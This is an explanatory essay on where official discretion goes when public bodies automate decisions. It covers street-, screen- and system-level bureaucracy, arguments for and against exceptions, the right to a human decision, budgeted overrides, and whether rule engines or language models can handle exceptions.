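# Human discretion and appeal routes in automated public administration

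## Discretion, and where it goes when decisions are automated

Public bodies decide millions of individual cases a year, such as who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes, whether a builder gets a permit, and how many hours of home care an older person can have. Officials once made all these decisions themselves. Software now makes many of them, or produces a result that an official uses to decide, and the term "automated decision system" covers both. Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case. A public body that automates decisions has to settle whether anyone keeps that freedom and, if so, whether that person supervises decisions as they are issued or hears appeals afterwards.

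Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone whose income in a calendar year is below €20,000. The system refuses Anna's claim because her recorded income is €20,400. In one version of this case, her employer reported a month's pay of €1,700 twice, and she actually earned €18,700. An official who enters the right figure and pays the benefit makes a correction, which means changing a result because the facts were wrong or somebody misapplied the rule.

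In the other version the record is accurate. Anna earned €18,700 this year, and the remaining €1,700 is back pay that a former employer owed her from the year before and paid late. The law counts income in the year a person receives it, so the system has made no error to correct. Paying Anna anyway would be an exception, which means departing from a correctly applied rule because it fits the case badly.

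A correction requires only evidence, and a payslip is usually enough. An exception requires a legal power, such as a hardship clause, which lets an official set a rule aside when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. Without such a power, even a sympathetic official cannot lawfully help Anna in the second version. The distinction between corrections and exceptions is less clear when the law is vague. If the statute mentions only "income" and nobody has settled whether back pay counts, the official must choose an interpretation, which is also a use of discretion.

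### Street-level bureaucracy

The standard account of how officials use this freedom dates from when most of them still worked on paper. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Lipsky (1980) argued that the staff of schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices have much in common. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning frontline officials who deal with citizens directly and have discretion over their cases.

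Their rules leave room for judgement because no legislature can foresee every case like Anna's. But teachers have large classes and welfare workers have huge caseloads, so people trained to respond to individuals have little time for each one and end up handling the public in bulk. Lipsky contrasts them with a drill sergeant, who can get recruits to march in step without knowing anything about their state of mind or their past. A welfare worker also has to process people en masse, but is supposed to take account of each person's circumstances. Street-level bureaucrats cope by inventing routines. In Lipsky's view, these routines at best let them treat people fairly and appropriately, and at worst lead to favouritism and stereotyping.

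This led him to his best-known claim, that the decisions and routines of frontline workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Parliament may set the income limit for Anna's benefit, but the habits of the office she deals with determine whether she is asked for two payslips or twelve, and whether anyone mentions the rule on back pay. Lipsky's own example is welfare administration, which tends to hold down the number of people who seek help even though few welfare workers openly discourage anyone.

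Discretion in Lipsky's sense is wider than lawful freedom. It includes shortcuts that no rule permits, such as favouring some clients when regulations forbid it. His book presents a theory grounded in observation, and he warned that it would not fit every occupation equally well. He also thought that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". When the book appeared, the Dutch student grants office had already made substantial progress towards doing so.

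### From street level to system level

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed that office and Dutch traffic enforcement through several decades of computerisation and described a sequence of three kinds of organisation.

At first, officials of the State Student Grants Department judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. The ministry regarded a grant as a favour more than a right. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to find out how they were doing. They gave women less than men, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study without help. Officials used their discretion in making the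 decision itself, with a superior's signature as the main check, so Anna might have done well or badly depending on who handled her file.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each step the office automated required it to standardise the step before. To print decisions from templates, the office needed a fixed set of categories, which made a standard method of assessment possible. With a standard method, the office knew exactly which facts its forms had to ask for. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice pressed a button to accept it.

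A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in detail. Staff who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants, and the computer decided the application and printed the letter. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a later restatement of the argument, places any remaining discretion in how staff read the form and typed it in. Staff could still adjust an entry to get the outcome they wanted. A clerk who felt for Anna could have entered her €1,700 under the previous year, and the computer would have awarded the benefit. The clerk would have had no legal power to make this exception, but the file would have looked ordinary because the change was recorded as a fact.

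Around 1996 the office reorganised again, partly because students were complaining and the staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Applicants increasingly entered their own details, and other data came through links to the tax authority and the municipalities. The typists began to disappear as well. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, an agency in which software decides most cases and its designers hold the discretion officials once had. The designers choose which definition of a term to use, how to turn a vague word into something a program can test, and which databases to connect. The designers of the student finance system, for example, had to translate the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation. A misreading built into the software affects every applicant the rule covers, not just one caseworker's files.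 In Anna's case, somebody would have made the choice that matters long before she applied, by defining income as the annual total in the tax record.

Traffic fines moved from the first stage to the second very quickly. Until 1990, several people could consider why a driver had been speeding. The police officer could give just a warning, the public prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. After 1990, roadside cameras photographed number plates, and a central collection agency issued fines from the files without human intervention. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was now the same whatever the circumstances.

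The first four rows of the table below condense a comparison by Bovens and Zouridis, and the last row adds the location of discretion.

| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Record data | Assess cases | Run the whole process and communicate with citizens |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
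| Law | Open | Detailed, little discretion | Detailed, no discretion for those who carry it out |
| Where discretion sits | In the decision | In what staff type in | In the design of the software |

Bovens and Zouridis confine the argument to large "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They leave open whether anything similar will happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Automation depends heavily on the form of the law, because an if/then rule translates easily into a decision tree, while a list of interests for an official to weigh does not. Size, centralisation and an alliance of lawyers, system designers and managers who want efficiency also encourage automation. Evidence from two agencies in one country cannot establish how general the sequence is, but it does show the mechanism in detail, particularly how automating one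 step creates pressure to formalise the next.

### What the computer decides and what it leaves

The restatement of 2020 draws on case studies that van Eck carried out in 2015 and 2016, which give an idea of the scale of automation. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit. The bank's system prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 a computer made the decision in 77% of cases, in a scheme with just under two million claimants. The system also adjusts the amount when the child turns 6 or 12, and parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it. The tax authority similarly fills in tax returns in advance, using employers' and other records. A computer decides about 90% of the 11 million returns submitted each year, which leaves roughly 1.1 million for officials.

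How a case gets into the remaining 23% or 10% is at least as important as the percentages. At the Social Insurance Bank, a civil servant takes over when the system flags a claim as a possible fraud risk, or when a case is international and the database lacks the necessary data. The tax authority uses fraud risk rules to select returns. Neither method has much to do with hardship. Anna has a domestic employer, complete records and no signs of fraud, so a computer would handle her claim entirely under this kind of sorting. An agency can therefore employ many caseworkers and still send them very few of the people for whom a rule works badly.

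Errors are also hard to correct. The tax decision sets a person's official income, which other public bodies use for means-tested schemes, so one wrong entry can spread through several agencies. Zouridis and colleagues report that the systems had difficulty giving a decision retroactive effect, the usual legal way to correct an error. Staff could not delete a coded decision that the agency had withdrawn, only add a note that it was inaccurate. The content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable" even for IT experts, because both systems were old and successive staff had kept adding to them.

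### Discretion that moved or went out of sight

Since 2002 other researchers have tested the idea that discretion leaves the front line, and a review by Zouridis and colleagues finds that their work only partly supports it. In a 2004 study of Dutch inspectorates, Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn found that information technology reduced inspectors' leeway, but that inspectors acted strategically to protect what they had. In 2007, Jorna and Wagenaar found in two Dutch cases that operational staff kept their freedom to interpret and choose, and that the technology concealed this freedom instead of shifting it elsewhere. Managers, lawyers and policymakers had previously learned what caseworkers were doing by talking to them, but could no longer see caseworkers' choices once work instructions and management reports replaced those conversations.

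Research finds both that discretion has moved to system designers and that front-line officials still use it out of sight. The two findings probably describe different degrees of automation. When someone reads a document and types in what it means, they can bend the entry, and the report that reaches a manager contains only that entry. When the figure comes straight from another agency's database, nobody can bend it this way, and the choice has passed to whoever designed the link. Zouridis and colleagues allow for both, and accept that in complex areas of law officials can still influence a case through the information they enter.

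They also identify newer holders of discretion. The traffic fines agency gave a small group of software developers their own building and left them free to devise new applications and improvements to the existing systems. At the tax authority, data analysts look for patterns that suggest which returns to examine more closely. Ministers and senior managers formally decide whether to adopt what these people propose, but the authors argue that in practice the developers steer much of what gets built, without ever seeing an individual case.

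### Where a person can stand

A public body can place a human at four points in this process. The earliest is when the facts are entered. Someone who records Anna's circumstances can spot the duplicated payslip before any decision is made, so this is a good point for correcting errors, but the only way to make an exception here is to falsify the entry. In system-level agencies, citizens now do much of this work by checking a form that the agency has filled in for them. The agencies rely on them to report errors, although Zouridis and colleagues note that the procedure for changing one's data does not always work well.

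Software can also supply a score, a flag or a recommendation and leave the decision to an official, so that a citizen's entitlement does not change until the official acts. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trying out an arrangement of this kind for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In a Targeted Case Review, DWP staff check whether an existing claim is correct. According to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, claimants have to provide evidence of their circumstances, and the department recovers overpayments and may prosecute or impose a penalty. The department planned to recruit 5,900 agents for the work by March 2025.

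In December 2024 a minister said that algorithm-driven risk scoring played no part in choosing which Universal Credit claims to review, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026 the department was testing an AI model for this purpose. It says that the model will only help to select claims and that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In October 2026 the department told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The two 2026 statements are compatible because a member of staff reviews a claim before any such referral.

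The department's assurance is about the outcome of a review, but the model affects who is reviewed in the first place. IBTimes UK reports concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants, and a scrupulous reviewer cannot remove all of them. If the model picks one group of claimants more often than another with the same error rate, that group will face more demands for documents and have more of its mistakes discovered, even if staff judge every file correctly.

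Other DWP tools give advice closer to the decision. One model flags high-risk requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit, and an agent then reviews them. DWP told a parliamentary committee that agents had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. That figure leaves out the flagged requests that agents approved, which one would also need to know to judge how independent the agents are. Another tool, "online medical matching", helps agents decide claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. The department maintains that agents do not "simply accept the result", as quoted in The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*.

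Further along, an official can override the system by replacing its result with a different one before the decision is issued. If the official does nothing, the system's result becomes the decision, whereas advice that nobody acts on leaves the case undecided. An override can correct a mistake, such as a wrong figure for Anna's income, or make an exception if the law allows one. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s formally had this power, with their button to accept or reject, but accepting had already become routine. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 in which most errors arose where an expert system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the screen-level arrangement, which mixes person and machine, may be the worst of the three.

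The last place for discretion is the appeal, after the decision has gone out. A different official of the same body may reconsider the case (internal review), a tribunal may decide it afresh (merits review), or a court may decide whether the decision was lawful (judicial review). In both of the agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied, nobody looked at an ordinary case until there was an appeal or objection, and appeals against traffic fines were rare. The person who hears the appeal may also have less power than the officials whom the software replaced. The old traffic law let a prosecutor reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not. Zouridis and colleagues observe the same effect on the courts, because automation requires detailed regulation, which leaves judges little discretion too. Such a judge could still correct the error of Anna's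 duplicated payslip but, like the computer, could not disregard her back pay.

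## Deciding which decisions need a person who can make exceptions

A legislature could let officials, or the judge who hears Anna's appeal, disregard her back pay. People argued about such powers long before computers, and most of their reasons apply to any general rule, whether a clerk or a program carries it out.

### The case for exceptions

The classic argument comes from Aristotle, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that all law is universal, but that on some subjects no universal statement is always correct. Lawmakers therefore write rules that suit most cases, knowing that the rules will sometimes go wrong. When the wording does not suit a case, an equitable person decides it by asking "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. Although he calls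 equity a correction of law, he is describing exceptions, since he attributes the fault to the variety of human affairs and not to the law or its author.

To apply his test to Anna, an official has to ask why the benefit has an income limit. If Parliament wanted to help people whose wages are low year after year, it would probably have ignored a sum that arrived a year late. If it wanted to help people who are short of money now, the €1,700 should count, because Anna has it. The official cannot decide whether to count the money just by knowing that Anna is struggling.

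In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka (2017) gives a reason for discretion that would hold even if legislators foresaw every case. He spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States, which helped people apply for food stamps, public housing and help with heating costs. On his first day the case managers were fully booked, and he had to turn away clients without appointments, many of whom had taken time off work to come. That afternoon a case manager whose client had not turned up told him he could come to her about someone without an appointment if he thought they needed to see her, but his instructions did not define need.

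Zacka argues that frontline officials have to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful at once, and that these demands conflict in ways that depend on the person at the desk. An agency can write rules to settle some of these conflicts, but if it tries to settle all of them, it prejudges cases nobody has seen yet.

According to Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, many people who want a human involved in automated decisions assume that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Whether software could make some exceptions itself is a separate question. Binns also cautions that individual justice has to fit with other kinds of justice, and that human judgement becomes a source of unfairness if some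 people get it and others do not.

In *Fewer Rules, Better People*, the philosopher Barry Lam makes a broader case for discretion in criminal justice and large organisations, using examples from policing to artificial intelligence. A review in Publishers Weekly found his argument "mostly anecdotal", and so is much other writing in favour of discretion. A wise and well-informed official could improve on a general rule, but evidence is needed to show whether the officials a public body actually employs would do so.

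### The case against

Suppose Ben has the same income as Anna, including €1,700 in late wages, but a different official refuses to make an exception for him. Ben has a grievance that he would not have had if both had been refused. The principle that officials should treat like cases alike allows exceptions, but it requires that if Anna gets one, Ben gets one too. Officials in separate offices may never learn of each other's decisions.

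Exceptions also make the law harder to predict. If the income limit is fixed at €20,000, Anna can work out in December whether an extra shift will make her lose the benefit, but if officials can waive the limit, she has to guess whether they will. The law stays more predictable when officials may depart from a rule only in the citizen's favour, because everyone below the limit can still count on being paid.

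In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". He believed the worst injustice happens where officials have little guidance, because emotion and political favouritism then influence their decisions. His model of good law was the federal tax regulations, which ran to more than four thousand pages. He also praised the Social Security Administration, where computers already did most of the work on old-age claims and staff dealt with the few that people disputed.

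However, Davis wanted governments to remove only the discretion that serves no purpose, and to control the rest by making rules, disclosing officials' reasoning and having others review their decisions. He aimed to find "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances". The sociologist Reiss (1970) reviewed the book in *Culp: Discretionary Justice* and replied that Davis never explained how to find this optimum. Davis also had no before-and-after studies to show that his remedies would reduce injustice. Reiss doubted that more rules would always mean less discretion, since officials with more rules have more to choose from.

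Bovens and Zouridis found that the old Dutch student grants office gave women smaller grants, which is a good example of what worried Davis. Officials were free to look at each applicant individually, but they relied on the stereotype that women saved money by sewing their own clothes. Nobody had to find out whether a particular applicant could sew, or how much she saved by it.

A written rule can contain the same prejudice. Hansard's *training college students grants* (1948) records a British member of parliament asking why women in teacher training who lived at home received £12 a year less than men. The minister answered that the distinction was "of long standing" and went back to a difference in cost between men's and women's colleges. He was already considering ending it. The British rule was no fairer than the Dutch habit, but it was much easier to find and remove, because anyone could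 read the £12 in the provisions and one amendment would end it for every student. Somebody would have had to compare the files of men and women in similar circumstances to discover the Dutch practice.

In 2024 the Dutch education ministry admitted that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to get home visits to check for grant fraud, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* (2024). This is evidence of unequal suspicion, but unequal leniency is harder to measure because it requires knowing how officials treated comparable people before and after they had the power to be lenient.

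American criminal courts provide such a comparison, which Huq (2020) uses as evidence against human review in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Federal sentencing guidelines bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court began to give them more freedom to depart. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. In one of the studies Huq cites, Crystal Yang estimated that a defendant could receive a sentence six months longer by coming before a harsher judge. She also found that racial disparities increased, after she controlled for many characteristics of the offender and the crime.

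Some of the new variation between judges might be good exceptions that the old guidelines had prevented, though Huq doubts it. The racial disparities are harder to explain this way, but he notes that only some studies find them. Sentencing also differs greatly from benefits administration, since judges sit in public and defendants usually have lawyers. Fewer people are watching when a caseworker waives a rule, so there is little reason to expect more equal results there.

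### Leniency for people who ask well

Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Stories like this make it look as if human review takes little effort and is obviously worthwhile. Huq asks readers to imagine a second group, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors. The system has correctly refused them, but they appeal anyway and some of them win.

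He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, and he sees no easy way for an official to tell honest people like Catherine from scheming people like Elizabeth. Records could settle Catherine's case because she needed a correction. Someone who wants an exception often has to persuade an official that a rule is unusually harsh on them, which gives a practised speaker or a good adviser more influence.

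On Zacka's first morning, a man with two screaming children lost his temper when he heard that he could not see anyone that day. Zacka thought of dropping everything to help him, but then asked himself about the people who had stayed calm, "Should their needs be ignored simply because they did not raise their voice?"

Levesque (2024) describes a related pattern, "analog privilege", in which elites get human attention while everyone else gets automated treatment. Examples include legal services, where the well-off pay for a human representative, and content moderation, where a select few get human review. Neither Huq nor Zacka measured how leniency in a benefits office varies with class or eloquence, but such variation is plausible enough that a public body should record who asks for exceptions and who gets them.

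### Is there a right to a human decision?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Huq considers and rejects four justifications for such a right: humans might be more accurate overall, people might have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the state might owe everyone a reasoned and individual decision, or human decisions might have good effects on the wider system.

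Huq argues that the hope for mercy cannot support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. He adds that where the law has fixed a closed list of relevant facts, human review will rarely add anything, since other facts cannot change the outcome. If the list leaves out something important, he thinks the agency should repair the system for everyone, and that rescuing individuals may even delay the repair. He also doubts that a human decision is more dignified, because a hurried stranger who assesses someone's failings can humiliate them in a way that a machine does not.

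Because the list is closed, a reviewer can help Anna only if the law lets them go beyond the rule. This does not rule out giving a reviewer that power. Aristotle's argument is about exactly the cases in which an official has correctly applied a complete list and the outcome is still wrong. Huq's evidence on accuracy does not rule it out either. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions worse by changing the results of risk assessments. Researchers can check a prediction of reoffending against what happened later, but they cannot check in this way whether Anna deserved an exception.

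Huq's preference for repairing the system is much harder to answer, because a new rule also helps people who never ask for an exception. But he accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. He also accepts that officials with some discretion can help keep the law open to revision, although he sees this as a matter of institutional design and not of individual rights. His argument therefore leaves a public body free to allow exceptions where they would do some good.

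In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) judges the European right to a human decision by its aims, which range from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl wants legal mechanisms that support human agency in ways other than placing a human in the loop. A commentator in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up Huq's alternative as a right to better decisions, "whether by humans or by machines". To find out whether exceptions improve decisions, one has to count the people officials help wrongly as well as those they help rightly.

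### How much discretion does more good than harm

In an example with invented figures, a scheme handles 10,000 cases a year, and its rule fits 200 people badly and the other 9,800 well. Officials who may make exceptions grant them to 120 of the 200. The other 80 either never ask or don't convince an official. Officials also grant exceptions to 300 people whom the rule fits well and who have no good claim to one.

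Let H be the hardship that a justified exception prevents, and C the harm that an unjustified one does, including the unfairness to people who followed the rule. Discretion does more good than harm when 120 × H is greater than 300 × C, or H is more than 2.5 times C. The scheme can therefore be worth having even though officials in this example make more unjustified exceptions than justified ones.

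The break-even point depends heavily on how many cases the rule fits badly. If the rule suits all but 50 of the 10,000, and officials judge as well as before, they grant 30 justified exceptions and about 305 unjustified ones, so H has to be about ten times C to break even. If officials instead learn to turn down half of the unjustified requests they granted in the original example, the required ratio of H to C falls from 2.5 to 1.25.

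A public body can also vary how much discretion it gives officials. With a narrow power, limited to severe and well-documented hardship, officials might grant 80 justified and 50 unjustified exceptions. The medium power is the one described above. With a wide power to do whatever seems fair, they might grant 140 justified and 900 unjustified exceptions, because most good cases already succeed under the narrower powers and the wide power lets through many more weak ones.

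The table compares these powers in three schemes. For a late-payment fee, H is €150 and C is €100. For rent support, H is €10,000, because losing the payment can lead to eviction, and C is €1,000. For a fire-safety permit, H is €5,000 in costs the builder avoids, and C is €20,000, because an unsafe building endangers other people. The amounts are net benefits before the cost of handling requests.

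| Officials' power | Justified exceptions | Unjustified exceptions | Late fee | Rent support | Fire-safety permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Narrow | 80 | 50 | +€7,000 | +€750,000 | −€600,000 |
| Medium | 120 | 300 | −€12,000 | +€900,000 | −€5,400,000 |
| Wide | 140 | 900 | −€69,000 | +€500,000 | −€17,300,000 |

For rent support, the medium power gives the highest net benefit. Going from narrow to medium adds 40 justified exceptions worth €400,000 and 250 unjustified ones that cost €250,000. Going from medium to wide adds €200,000 in benefits and €600,000 in costs. Comparing steps like this is one way to look for the optimum that Davis left undefined. An agency should widen the power for as long as the added justified exceptions are worth more than the added unjustified ones cost.

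The late fee justifies at most a narrow power to make exceptions, and even that may cost too much to run. If 300 people apply and each request takes €30 of staff time, the agency spends €9,000 to gain €7,000. For the fire-safety permit, the best choice is no power at all, even though the sums at stake are larger. High stakes strengthen the case for exceptions only when the person whom the rule fits badly bears most of the harm. An unjustified exception to the permit rule endangers other people, so the higher stakes are a reason to keep that rule strict.

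Real agencies know these numbers only roughly, and unjustified requests will probably increase once people learn that officials grant exceptions. The totals also don't show who benefits. Suppose only half of the 200 people the rule fits badly are confident with forms and officials. Officials could help 120 people by helping 60 from each half, or by helping 90 confident people and 30 others. The table would be the same, but in the second case a person's chance of relief would depend mostly on how well they ask.

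### When officials have a limited number of exceptions

In many services, granting one exception leaves less room for others, because hospital beds or housing places are limited, or because managers notice an official who departs from the standard result too often. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who has a fixed number of overrides and has to decide when to use them.

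In a model by Pokharel and colleagues, two households arrive in each period and only one can be given a place. The default gives it to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the other one. The gain in total welfare from an override is how much more the other household would benefit from the place, or zero if the default is already the better choice. The model assumes that benefits are random and unrelated to how badly off a household is, so the default is best half of the time. The official has K overrides to use over T periods and sees the gain in each period before deciding whether to use one.

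Using an override now means not having it later. Write V(τ, k) for the total welfare that the official can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. The best policy is to override whenever the gain is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what the extra override would be worth in the periods that remain. With two periods and a single override, this threshold is simply the average gain that the official can expect in the second period.

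The distribution of gains affects when an official should use an override. For example, suppose that at two agencies half of all periods offer no gain and the average gain in the other half is 3, so the threshold in the first period is 1.5. At the first agency every gain is 3, so the official should use the override at the first opportunity. At the second, nine gains out of ten are 1 and the tenth is 21, so the official should pass over a gain of 1 and wait, even though the override may go unused.

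The main theorem is that how often the official should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, but not on their size. If every gain becomes ten times larger, so does the value of saving an override, and the official makes the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for families of distributions whose members are all shifted or stretched versions of one basic shape. In one two-period calculation, a distribution with more extreme gains lowered the chance of an override in the first period from about 33% to 28%. Over 20 periods with five overrides, officials facing very unequal gains should save most of their overrides for the end, while those facing similar gains should spend them at a nearly constant rate.

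Therefore, for a public body that limits exceptions, a monthly quota that expires suits a service where hardship is mild and evenly spread. It would do damage where a few cases are catastrophic, because officials would use up their exceptions on minor cases before the quota expired. The model cannot be used to set the size of the quota, because it assumes that officials see every gain perfectly and never make an unjustified exception, so a larger quota never does harm. The calculation with 10,000 cases includes those mistakes. Its result depends heavily on the ratio of H to C, but multiplying both by ten changes only the relative cost of handling requests.

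Pokharel and colleagues also examined records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and gives more support. The caseworkers had no scoring formula, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 household features to learn the usual pattern of placements. They counted a placement as discretionary if it differed from the tree's prediction.

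Caseworkers' use of discretion varied with the space available and the time of week and year. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern were 19% lower. The odds that they would choose transitional housing when the pattern predicted a shelter were about 10% higher, though this estimate is statistically weak. The odds of any departure from the pattern were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were also higher in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months.

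This fits the idea that officials ration their exceptions, but the researchers point out that staffing could also explain the calendar pattern. For instance, a household that waits through the weekend may be in worse condition by Monday. The tree is also only an estimate of the caseworkers' normal practice, so anything they knew that the 34 features left out will look like discretion. Nobody measured whether the households did better as a result. The data do show that two similar households could get different treatment because of who had moved out the week before. Some of that is unavoidable when places are scarce, but it would be much harder to defend in a scheme like Anna's, where one person's benefit does not use up another's.

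### A test for choosing decisions

A public body can decide where to provide for exceptions by asking four questions about each type of decision.

*How exact are the criteria?* Ages, dates and sums of money leave little to interpret, while words such as "suitable" or "reasonable" require judgement even in ordinary cases. Some statutes allow full automation only where officials have no discretion. Exact criteria make a decision easy to automate, but exceptions can still be needed, as with Anna's income limit.

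How much the cases vary determines how many people an automated rule fits badly. Complaints are a poor guide to that number because they come from people who know how to complain. Experienced staff could instead read a random sample of files in full and talk to some of the people concerned. If the rule fits 2% of cases badly, a sample of 500 should contain about ten such cases.

The agency has to consider how much harm it would do by wrongly refusing an exception or wrongly granting one, and whether anyone could reverse that harm. An appeal afterwards may be enough for a late fee, because the agency can refund it with interest. But a tenant who lost their home after a benefit payment stopped cannot get the past year back, so somebody needs the power to make an exception before the payment stops.

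*Could the legislature or the agency rewrite the rule?* If the badly fitting cases have a common feature that the agency can check, a new rule is usually better than individual exceptions. Parliament could count wages in the year the employer owed them. Anna, Ben and everyone else with late wages would then get the benefit without having to ask. Rewriting works less well for a tenant who missed a deadline because a violent partner hid her post, since the next case will involve different facts. It also takes time, so officials may need a temporary power to make exceptions while the old rule is in force. Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases can help diagnose faults in a system, so an agency that records its reasons for each exception can use them to decide what to amend next.

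The table applies the questions to five decisions, with answers that an agency would need to check against its own cases.

| Decision | Criteria | Variety of cases | Harm | Can a new rule fix it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding fine | Exact | Low | Small and refundable | Mostly | Corrections on appeal, and amendments for recurring problems such as missing signs |
| Benefit refused because of back pay | Exact | One recurring problem | Moderate, and the agency can pay later | Yes | New rule, with a temporary power until it takes effect |
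| Stopping rent support | Exact | High | Eviction, which is hard to reverse | Partly | An official who can make exceptions before payment stops |
| Hours of home care | Vague | High | Injury or decline | No | An official who decides every case, with software as advice |
| Fire-safety permit | Exact | Moderate | Danger to other people | Partly | No individual exceptions, and specialists who revise the rule |

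## Whether software can make the exceptions itself

The arrangements proposed so far leave exceptions to officials, on the common assumption that a computer can only apply the rule it has. How true this is depends on the software an agency uses, which might be a program that executes written rules, a statistical model trained on past decisions, or a language model that can read Anna's letter about her late wages.

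### Exceptions written into the code

Programs have handled exceptions for decades. In 1986 the computer scientist Marek Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe the usual pattern in such laws as a requirement that applies unless B is true, unless C overrides B. Anna's benefit could follow this pattern. Her income must be below €20,000, unless the excess is back pay from an earlier year. That exception would not apply if she had asked her employer to pay her late. A program that checks these conditions in order would pay Anna.

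The program would be applying a longer rule, though, rather than departing from one. Whoever listed back pay as an exception made the actual decision. Suppose Carla is over the limit because her employer overpaid her in December and took the money back in January. If nobody anticipated this, the program refuses her, even though her case is at least as good as Anna's.

Where the law does list its exceptions, ordinary code is more dependable than a language model. Simpson and colleagues, whose company develops a rule engine, compared it with eight language models on 225 test cases. The engine got every case right because it was executing the rules that defined the right answers. In March 2026 the language model Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under a fictional law with exceptions nested three deep. The researchers ran the seven failed cases ten times each and never got a correct answer.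 All the errors in the March tests were refusals of people or claims that qualified. Telling the model to check each exemption separately reduced the wrong refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals.

By April most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An agency that had tested the model in March would by then have been relying on out-of-date results.

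### Models trained on past decisions

A statistical model can pick up exceptions that nobody wrote down. If officials usually disregarded back pay, and their files recorded it, a model trained on those files could learn to disregard it too. It would also learn the officials' prejudices, and it would miss any exception that depended on something rare or unrecorded.

*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives a more general reason why such models handle unusual cases badly. Training fixes a boundary between, say, claims to pay and claims to refuse. An official who meets a new kind of case can consider what the policy is for and move the boundary before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with high confidence. Developers can revise it only afterwards, and often only if someone reports the mistake, which does not always happen.

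Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company allowed them, and its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not feeding. The moderators argued about what the policy was for and where its limits should be. An algorithm later took over this work and classified the same kinds of photograph according to its training.

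The argument is a theory illustrated by cases, and it describes what officials can do more than what they usually do. The Dutch grant officials pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal without rethinking anything. But they could have stopped at an odd case, and a trained classifier has no equivalent step.

Language models weaken this contrast. An agency can include the purpose of the income limit in the instructions, along with Anna's letter, and the model can consider the letter in light of that purpose before it answers, even if its training included no case about late wages. There is some evidence that models can reason this way. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments that separate a rule's wording from its purpose, for example when shoes are banned to keep a floor clean and a visitor walks in with filthy bare feet. Earlier work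 had found very high correlations between people's and models' judgements in some of these studies.

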